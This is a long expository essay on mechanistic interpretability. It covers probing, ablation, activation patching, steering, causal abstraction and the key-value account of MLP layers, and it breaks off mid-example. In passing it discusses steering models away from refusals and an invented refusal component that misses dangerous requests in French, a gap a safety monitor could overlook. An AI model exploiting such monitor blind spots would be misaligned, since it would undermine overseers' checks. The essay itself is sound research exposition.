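# When simplified functional stories about network components stop being true

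## What a transformer computes and what a functional story says about it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most current models are transformers, a 2017 design in which a stack of similar layers changes a list of vectors step by step. Training sets the billions of numbers inside those layers. Developers choose the training procedure, but they do not choose, and mostly do not know, what the finished numbers compute.

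Interpretability research tries to find out what a network computes, and its mechanistic branch does so by studying the numbers inside the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers mostly produce much shorter descriptions, such as "this head copies names", "this layer stores facts" or "this direction stands for French". Each of these is a functional story, meaning a claim about what a component does that leaves out the arithmetic. Such a story can be accurate on some models and inputs and wrong on others, so it matters where each one holds.

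### From a prompt to a prediction

Given the prompt "The Louvre is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Paris". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. This example treats each word as one token, though a real vocabulary may split a rarer word such as "Louvre" into several. A table called the embedding then supplies a vector for each token, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each of the seven vectors starts a residual stream, the running vector at one token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

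A layer makes two additions. With x for the stream, they are

x ← x + Attention(x)

x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the vector at each position is the embedding plus everything the layers added, which is why researchers can speak of one component's contribution. The equations leave out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that depends on the input remains, so the contributions are not perfectly independent.

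Attention moves information between positions. At the last token, "of", the stream initially contains nothing about museums, and no rule about what tends to follow "of" would yield "Paris". Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Each attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each often 64 or 128 numbers long. To update "of", the head takes the dot product of the query at "of" with the key at each position so far and divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by a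 fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at "of". If the query at "of" matches the key at "Louvre", the head moves information about the Louvre to the end of the prompt. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and they can vary separately from the values and fourth matrix, which determine what gets moved.

The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position on its own:

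MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector to a wider one, typically with four times as many entries. The function σ is simple and nonlinear; the original transformer used one that replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ maps the result back to the original width. Each entry of the wider vector is a neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its row of W₁, adds a constant, applies σ, and adds its column of W₂, scaled by the result, to the stream. Many current models depart from this textbook form. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), mentions gated MLPs, as in Llama 3, and mixtures of experts, as in DeepSeek-V3, where each token passes through only a few of many MLPs.

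After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "of" by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. "Paris" gets the highest probability if the vector, which is the sum of all the additions, has a larger dot product with the row for "Paris" than with any other row.

### Features, directions and the three stories

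An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given input. Anyone with access to the model can record every activation, but it is hard to work out what they represent. Interpreting single neurons, the obvious place to start, is difficult because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning either. Elhage and colleagues observe that the model would behave the same if the whole stream were rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match.

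Researchers therefore often look for directions. A direction is a fixed vector v in activation space, and the dot product x·v measures how far an activation x extends along it. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues instead use "feature" for the geometric structure inside the network. Using the word only for the property leaves open whether the structure that represents it is a direction, a circle or something messier.

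Three functional stories recur. In the first, an MLP layer is a key-value memory in which each neuron's row of W₁ is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its column of W₂ is the value the layer adds when that pattern appears. In the second, an attention head is a lookup that finds the earlier position that fits the current query and copies information from it. In the third, a feature is a fixed direction, and the further the activation extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present.

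Functional stories are appealing because a network's weights are too numerous to reason from directly. If the residual stream has 4,096 entries and the MLP layer has four times as many neurons, the two matrices of that one layer hold about 134 million numbers. People can test a one-sentence description of those numbers and act on it. If a layer stores facts, an engineer might correct one there, and if deception is a direction, a monitor might watch it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. It splits the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Prediction on arbitrary inputs is a demanding standard,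 because every test runs on a finite list of prompts.

### Four tools for testing a claim

Probing takes less work than the other tests. A researcher collects activations from prompts with known labels, say texts about France and texts about other countries, and fits a simple classifier, usually a linear one of the form w·x + b. If the probe sorts new prompts correctly, the feature can be read from that place in the network. If it fails, the feature may still be there in a form too complicated for a linear probe. A more powerful probe may succeed only because it computes the feature from other clues. To control for this, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones.

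Ablation removes a component's output and measures what changes. If "Paris" becomes much less likely without a certain head, that head was contributing. The later layers still need a vector in place of the missing output, so researchers have to choose one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the usual choices: zeros, the average over a dataset, or the component's activation on another input. The argument for using another input is that zeros and averages can push the network into states that no real text produces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the choice can change which components appear to matter. Researchers can also ablate a direction instead of a whole component. In amnesic probing, they replace x with x − (x·w/‖w‖²)w, which removes the part of x along the probe direction w, and then check whether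 the model's behaviour gets worse.

A large effect from ablating a component is more informative than a small one, because networks compensate for what was removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads in a language model, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to calculate this compensation for a single head. If the head adds 0.5 directly to the score of the right token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the drop would underestimate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

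Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in the city of" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in the city of" and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. The reverse experiment puts a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run and tests whether the original was needed. The two experiments can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a small circuit that responds to the phrase "Nobel Peace" through the two word embeddings, one attention head and one neuron. Breaking any of these breaks the behaviour, but restoring the neuron alone brings it back, because the neuron's activation from the clean run already includes the upstream components' effects. A researcher who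 ran only the restoring version would report a circuit with one part. The transplanted activation may also not fit its new context. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this risk as a reason to add ablations, unrelated patches as controls, and prompts from outside the original set.

Steering replaces x with x + αv during the run, where v is the added vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. Researchers have used such vectors to push a model towards or away from refusing requests. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model ordinarily relies on it for that purpose. The added vector may shift several features at once or reach the output by a route that normal inputs never take. Barez and colleagues also call steering brittle,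 because a vector that works on one set of prompts or one model may fail on another.

### Present and used

Probing is the only one of the four tools that doesn't intervene on the network, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The architecture guarantees cases where information is present but unused. After the last attention layer, information can no longer move between positions. A probe would still find plenty about the Louvre in the vector at "Louvre", but that vector cannot affect the word predicted after "of".

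How accurately a probe reads a property from a component does not establish whether that component is involved in the model's answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recover linguistic properties from models that cannot use those properties for their task. In a vision model that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer positions from which a probe could barely read the count, although patching them flipped the model's answer. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching them had no effect.

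Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between decodability and causal influence in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to judge factual statements wrongly and used a truth probe whose direction, as a whole, influences the answers. To find which components of that direction carry the influence, they took 16,384 candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Of the 100 candidates most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting 16 directions that ranked high on both measures flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

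The contrast is smaller than those figures imply. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the directions on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the shared set flipped 12.2% and the probe-only set 8.5%. The small overlap between the two lists seems to be the more reliable finding. It suggests that the directions a probe weights most are a poor guide to the ones the model depends on.

Interventions support stronger causal claims than probes do, but they still have limits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. A successful probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing the layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, and those conditions are part of the claim. It does not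 establish that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

### Scope

The fullest treatment of those conditions concerns the third story, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, September 2026) asks whether it is a hypothesis at all. Counterexamples already exist to the claim that networks represent *all* their features as directions, but none can refute the claim that networks represent *some* features this way, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of them.

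Their remedy makes it possible to disprove claims that a feature is present or that the model uses it. Before testing, the researcher fixes the model, the place in it, the feature and the dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented if some linear readout at that place predicts it over that dataset with an average error below a stated tolerance. To claim that the model uses the feature, the researcher must also name an intervention on the representation, and the model's output must change in the way that the altered feature implies.

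The feature is the easiest of the four to leave vague, but its definition can change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. Researchers who tested only for black and white might have concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly. The choice of dataset matters as much. A set of word vectors called GloVe scored 75% on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one.

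The other two stories need the same four details specified. "This head copies names" is a claim about one head in one model, on some family of sentences, with some standard for what counts as copying; the same head may do something else on computer code. "This layer stores facts" doesn't specify which facts, in which phrasings, or whether "stores" means that a probe can find them or that deleting the layer's output loses them. Specifying the model includes specifying which saved version. Barez and colleagues point out that the components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists, so an explanation that holds for one saved version may not hold for the next.

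A story with a narrow scope can be good science, but it is harder to use in a safety argument, which usually concerns inputs that nobody has tried yet. The original dataset is evidence about those inputs only as far as there is reason to think they resemble it.

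## What makes a functional story true, and how tests of it mislead

The most developed account of what makes a functional story true is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability, partly to guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings.

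The theory treats a story as a small machine whose variables a researcher can change. The story is true of a network if changing one of its variables always produces the same output as changing the matching activations in the network. It isn't enough for the outputs to match when nothing is changed, because two very different machines can produce the same outputs.

### How to match a story to a network

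Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate the definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a network that receives two pairs of symbols, each symbol 0 or 1. The network must answer yes if the symbols match in both pairs or in neither. In the functional story, B₁ is 1 if the first two symbols are the same, B₂ is 1 if the last two are the same, and the answer is yes if B₁ equals B₂.

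The hand-built network has two neurons that take the first pair of symbols as input. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, with negative results set to zero. Their activations are equal exactly when the two symbols are the same, so B₁ corresponds to whether the activations are equal.

On the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. Suppose a researcher also runs an input whose first pair is 1, 0 and copies B₁ from there. In the story, B₁ becomes 0, which equals B₂, and the answer changes to yes. In the network, the matching change is to copy the two neurons' activations from the second run, and the network's answer changes to yes as well. This is activation patching under another name, the interchange intervention. In general, the story H is true of the network L if

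τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i in a stated set. Here ω turns a change to the network into the matching change to the story, and τ translates the network's state into values of the story's variables. In practice the stated set usually contains only swaps between real inputs, so the verdict is relative to the inputs that supply the swaps.

Geiger and colleagues report that in networks trained on the pairs task, unlike in the hand-built one, no group of neurons lined up with a step of the story, but rotating a layer's activation space revealed the steps. Each axis of the rotated space mixes many neurons. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting the axes until swapping values along them changes the network's answers as the story predicts. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps after which the network and the story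 give the same answer.

### A component that computes "a and b"

An invented case shows the dependence on inputs. Let a mean "the message asks for something dangerous" and b mean "the message is in English". A component outputs 1 when a and b are both true, and the model refuses whenever the component outputs 1. A researcher who studies the component on English messages concludes that it copies a, meaning that it detects dangerous requests.

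| a (dangerous) | b (English) | Component | Story: "copies a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On English messages, the story passes every test. The component's output always matches *a*, so a probe for *a* would be perfectly accurate. Ablating the component stops the refusals. Patching in its activation from a dangerous message makes the model refuse a harmless one, and the reverse patch removes a refusal. Interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, and testing a million more English messages would not change that.

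The story is false for a dangerous request in French, because the component outputs 0 and the model complies. Forcing the component to 1 still makes the model refuse, so the researcher correctly described the effect of the component's output but not what determines it.

Adding a few French messages to the test set may not reveal the problem either. If 2% of the messages are in French and half of those are dangerous, the story is wrong on only 1% of messages. A researcher could easily attribute those errors to noise, especially since real components seldom fit any story perfectly. A narrower story, "copies a on English messages", would be true. But to find it, the researcher has to suspect that language matters, and a real component may depend on many conditions that nobody has thought to vary.

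### Whether the criterion is too easy to meet

So far the translation between story and network has been simple, but a flexible enough translation can make almost any story fit. As Geiger and colleagues recount, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem decades ago when they argued that loose accounts of what it means to run a computation are trivial, because they imply that nearly any physical system runs nearly any program.

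*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a version of this for neural networks. If the translation may be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input exactly, and that for any given answer, each layer has some activation that produces it. A flexible enough translation can then recover the inputs from the activations, compute the answer that the story implies after a swap, and select an activation that produces that answer. The translation therefore performs the story's computation itself, and the network only has to preserve the input and produce the output.

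The experiments went further than the theorem, because they also covered networks that could not do the task. On the pairs task, flexible maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in networks with random, untrained weights. Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model should complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The candidate story had one variable, for the order of the names. Flexible maps matched it to untrained models with 100% accuracy at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect scores from the start of training.

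An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Rotations fit the untrained models much less well, and their scores rose roughly in step with the largest model's ability to do the task, as one would hope if the test tracks something real. But a researcher who allows only rotations assumes in advance that the network represents the story's variables linearly, and will miss any that it does not. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the simpler map is more trustworthy here but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a simple map can learn part of the task.

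A better reply, I think one should say, is to test the map on inputs unlike those that shaped it.

Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another. Accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had memorised the names. Held-out sentences with familiar names had not exposed this. An ordinary test set can therefore miss the problem, so the new inputs have to differ in a way that should not matter if the story is true. Geiger and colleagues also link the choice of which translations to allow with generalisation and prediction.

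Even with a strict translation, other stories may pass the same test equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough for a computer to search its possible explanations extensively. Starting from the network, they found 85 subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent ways to read each one's neurons as logic gates. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

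As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of ways to read a network as logic gates rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks, and preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

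Méloux and colleagues take seriously the reply that uniqueness may not matter. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but predict the same results, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict or control the XOR network can likewise use any explanation that lets them do so. The reply is convincing when the rival explanations agree on every input of interest, which can be checked for XOR because it has only four clean inputs. The possible inputs to a language model can't all be listed this way. "Copies a" and "computes a and b" agree on all English messages, but a monitor built on the wrong one would miss the French request. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

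### Patches that work by an unused route

A successful patch along a direction seems to show that the network uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the inference can fail. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal from input to output. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output of the x = 5 run, even though the patch did not change h₃.

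The same thing can happen with any two perpendicular directions of this kind. Let v_disc be a unit vector that distinguishes the two prompts but has no downstream effect, and v_dorm one that affects the output but does not distinguish the prompts. Patching along v = (v_disc + v_dorm)/√2 gives

patched activation = act_B + ½(d_A − d_B)(v_disc + v_dorm)

where d_A and d_B are the amounts of v_disc in the two original activations. The difference along the useless direction sets the size of a push along the effective one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They expect it to be common in MLP layers, where many directions have no effect on the layer's output, and argue that it can also explain why edits to a fact succeed in layers that may not store it.

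For a real case, the researchers used GPT-2 and the task of naming the recipient. Distributed alignment search found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and in that case further experiments on the mechanism confirmed its role. They recommend seeking that kind of additional evidence before trusting a patch.

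Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test removes the part of a direction that has no downstream effect and checks whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues applied this test to h₃, the one unit that everyone agrees carries the signal. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the h₃ direction counts as having no effect. With that part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃ even though it is the correct answer.

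Wu and colleagues also doubt the GPT-2 example. Makelov and colleagues rated each patch by how much it narrowed the gap between the two names' scores. The MLP patches flipped the answer as predicted between 0.0% and 4.2% of the time, in a model that gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The reply succeeds against the test, but the first toy patch still does not describe the network well, because the network never uses h₂ on an ordinary input. Rejecting every patch that creates an unnatural state would not help, because it would also rule out patching h₃ alone, which gives (1, 0, 5), another state that no input produces.

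The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) moves the dispute away from directions with no effect. It starts with the obviously false claim that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The researchers nonetheless trained a map in Pythia-1B under which swapping the subject's gender shifted the model towards the other form of the verb. The map joins a direction that separates the prompts by gender to a direction that controls the verb. Both directions exist in the model, but competence in English does not require a connection between them.

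This map was barely more flexible than a rotation, since it only rotated the layer and then applied a linear transformation to two of the new axes. Rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect, though the paper proves that they can produce such false features under stricter conditions. Allowing only linear maps therefore reduces the triviality problem but does not eliminate it.

A second experiment tested a plausible story. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one because 7 + 4 exceeds 9, and an earlier benchmark had proposed that language models compute a similar carry variable. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B. The slightly more flexible map found a match, and swaps along it changed answers by ten, as a carry would. But deleting the two dimensions involved only lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of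 dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model adds without the carry variable, because the drop was slightly larger than with random deletions and later layers may have compensated.

Another useful check from the paper is to look at where unaltered prompts lie. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, prompts with singular subjects already lie in the region where the model produces singular verbs. In the two false cases, the prompts separate along one line, the output changes along a perpendicular one, and only the patch connects the two.

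### Explanations that fail on new inputs

Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. According to Makelov and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2021 that this method can give the same neuron conflicting labels on different datasets. Each label may still describe its own dataset well.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured a similar failure for whole mechanisms. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The trained models appeared to use a readable algorithm in which the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is and the second attends to the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth. To test how much this description leaves out,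 the researchers replaced the second layer's queries and keys with simplified versions derived from 1,000 training strings.

Reducing the queries and keys to four dimensions left nearly 100% of predictions unchanged on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing was familiar. On unfamiliar patterns, the original models were still almost perfect, but the simplified ones often gave different answers. To generalise, the original models relied partly on the dimensions that had seemed unnecessary.

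Simplification could also lead a researcher to overestimate a model. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, the original models were right about 75% of the time, and a simplified version that forced the second layer to attend to a single bracket did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between simplified and original versions of larger models of computer code when they moved from Java to other programming languages. The gaps were larger for predictions that needed a precise rule, such as matching brackets.

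Ablations can mislead in a related way. *The Hydra Effect* reports that later layers compensate for an ablation, but this compensation may work only on familiar inputs. An ablation that is harmless in testing could then be damaging on unfamiliar inputs.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, because every training string satisfied both or neither. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that no bracket closes before it has opened. The models differed in number of layers, number of heads, training settings and random seed, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had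 equal counts but improper nesting, and so satisfied only the counting rule.

Most models followed one rule or the other, but a small group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. These models could not have used that shortcut on familiar strings, where it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, tests on familiar data would have given little sign of it.

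Observing a model's internals only on familiar strings made it possible to predict, to a useful degree, which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. Some attention heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and models with such heads were more likely to follow the nesting rule. The natural interpretation is that these heads carry out the rule.

The researchers tested that story by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. This had substantial effects on unfamiliar strings, but accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, which would normally suggest that the attention patterns hardly matter. Across models, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24, so an ablation's effect on familiar data was a poor guide to its effect on unfamiliar data.

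The effect of ablation also depended on the kind of head. Some heads consistently attended to the offending positions, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less well after the ablation, as the story predicts. Other heads switched between offending and non-offending positions depending on how the string ended. Surprisingly, models with these heads followed the nesting rule *better* after the ablation, so the heads interfered with the rule even though they were a good sign that a model had learned it. In a second experiment, with 79 models that turned English statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but ablating it changed almost nothing.

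Li and colleagues conclude that predicting behaviour and identifying causes are separate goals, and that an explanation can achieve the first without the second. Causal evidence can still help with prediction, and they cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which features with a causal role on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than features without one.

Their own method also requires many models whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings can be checked, and these are rarely available. They compared such models to learn which heads signal the nesting rule. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that most circuit analysis examines a single model, and often a single saved version of it. With one model, a researcher cannot tell from an attention pattern alone whether the pattern supports a rule, accompanies it or interferes with it.

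## MLP layers as key-value memories

The claim that an MLP layer is a key-value memory begins with a piece of algebra. Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a sum of the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector. Applying this to W₂ turns the layer's formula into a sum over neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ + b₂, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x + bᵢ)

As before, neuron i's key kᵢ is its row of W₁ and its value vᵢ is its column of W₂. The match score mᵢ is large when the stream vector x points in the same direction as the key.

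This derivation holds for any weights. Even a layer with random weights has keys, match scores and values, so the formula alone is not evidence that a layer has stored anything. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, note that the formula nearly matches an older design called a neural memory, in which softmax makes the scores add up to one. An MLP layer's scores don't have to add up to one, so any number of neurons can contribute at full strength at once.

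The key-value story is informative because it includes three further claims: keys match patterns in text that people can recognise, values favour tokens that would sensibly come next, and only a few neurons matter for any one prediction. These claims would probably all be false for a random layer, and could be false for a trained one.

### Two keys in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the stream has two entries. One neuron responds to text about France and the other to text about Italy.

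| Neuron | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Italy | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |

In this example, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and we leave out the constants. The vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (0.75, 0.75) for "Europe".

The input (1, 0) scores 1 against the France key and 0 against the Italy key, so the layer returns (2, 0), exactly the France value. This output gives "Paris" a logit of 2, "Europe" 1.5 and "Rome" 0.

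The input (0.5, 0.5) half-matches both keys. The layer adds half of each value and returns (1, 1), which gives "Paris" and "Rome" a logit of 1 each and "Europe" 1.5. "Europe" is now the top token, although it isn't the top token for either value alone. A database lookup would have found no match, but this layer returns a blend that isn't one of its stored values.

The constants can change this. If each neuron subtracts 0.5 before applying σ, the half-matching input gets two scores of zero and the layer outputs zero. The input (1, 0) now gets a score of 0.5, and doubling the values restores its original output. Both versions fit the key-value formula, but only the one with constants acts like a lookup on these inputs. So whether a real layer retrieves or blends values depends on its weights and inputs.

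### What the keys and values of one model matched

Geva and colleagues tested the story on a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 247 million parameters and 4,096 neurons per layer. They drew ten keys at random from each layer, or 160 out of 65,536. For each key, they computed the match score on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs"). A graduate student then read each key's 25 highest-scoring prefixes and looked for patterns that at least three of them shared.

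The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts, depending on the layer, fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards more of them concerned meaning. One key in the last layer responded to passages that were about television shows but had no obvious wording in common.

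This is evidence for recognisable patterns, but the standard was lenient. Three texts out of 25 were enough to count as a pattern, one person judged each key, and nobody examined the far more numerous texts on which a key scores in the middle range. An average of 3.6 patterns per key is also hard to reconcile with the habit of giving each neuron a one-line label.

The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, as though it were the final state of the residual stream, and took the top token. They compared this token with the one that followed the key's highest-scoring text. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the agreement rate rose to 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are clearly related in the upper layers, even though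 more than 96% of neurons there failed the test.

The test is demanding because it counts only an exact match with one token after one text. The researchers also tried an easier version on the 100 values with the most confident predictions. For 46 of them, the predicted token followed at least one of the corresponding key's top 50 texts. The failure in lower layers may instead occur because those layers output information in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode.

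Evidence from this model counts against the claim that few neurons matter. On 4,000 new texts, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had a score above zero, which is roughly 400 to 2,000 neurons at once. In every layer, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value on at least 68% of the texts, as in the "Europe" case. In 60% of the exceptions, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of", and in 43% the text had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may hold very common patterns, while the layer combines neurons to handle the rest.

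### Values as concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, dropped the requirement that a value predict one particular token. Adding mᵢvᵢ to the stream multiplies the probability of a token w by

exp(mᵢ × e_w·vᵢ)

before softmax rescales everything, where e_w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The product e_w·vᵢ does not depend on the input, so each value ranks the whole vocabulary once and for all. The match score only sets how strongly that ranking applies.

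Annotators read the 30 highest-ranked tokens for each of 160 values from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, looking for concepts that at least four of the tokens shared. The top tokens for one GPT-2 value, for example, included "drinks", "coffee" and "tea". The annotators assigned 55% of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, compared with 23% and 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. People evidently find some patterns in noise, but the annotators found considerably more in real values, at every depth.

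The sum of the values was harder to interpret than the individual values. When annotators looked at a whole layer's output, they could assign only 20% of the tokens in the Wikipedia model and 12% in GPT-2, not counting punctuation and common function words. Later layers receive the sum, so interpreting each value separately is not enough to explain what the layer contributes.

In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues also tested the values by intervention. They picked ten GPT-2 values that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", fixed their match scores at 3, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting text. When they used an automatic toxicity grader to choose the ten values, the share fell only to 52.7%. Fixing the scores bypasses the keys, so the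 experiment supports the claim about values but not the claim that keys activate them in the right places.

### Gated layers have two keys per neuron

Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other current models use gated layers, in which neuron i adds

σ(gᵢ·x) × (kᵢ·x) × vᵢ

to the stream. The neuron now has two keys, gᵢ and kᵢ, and the layer multiplies the two matches. The function σ is usually Swish, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or the similar GELU. Both are close to zero for very negative inputs but dip slightly below zero for mildly negative ones.

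Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, spell out what this does to the sign of the activation. With Swish, some example numbers are:

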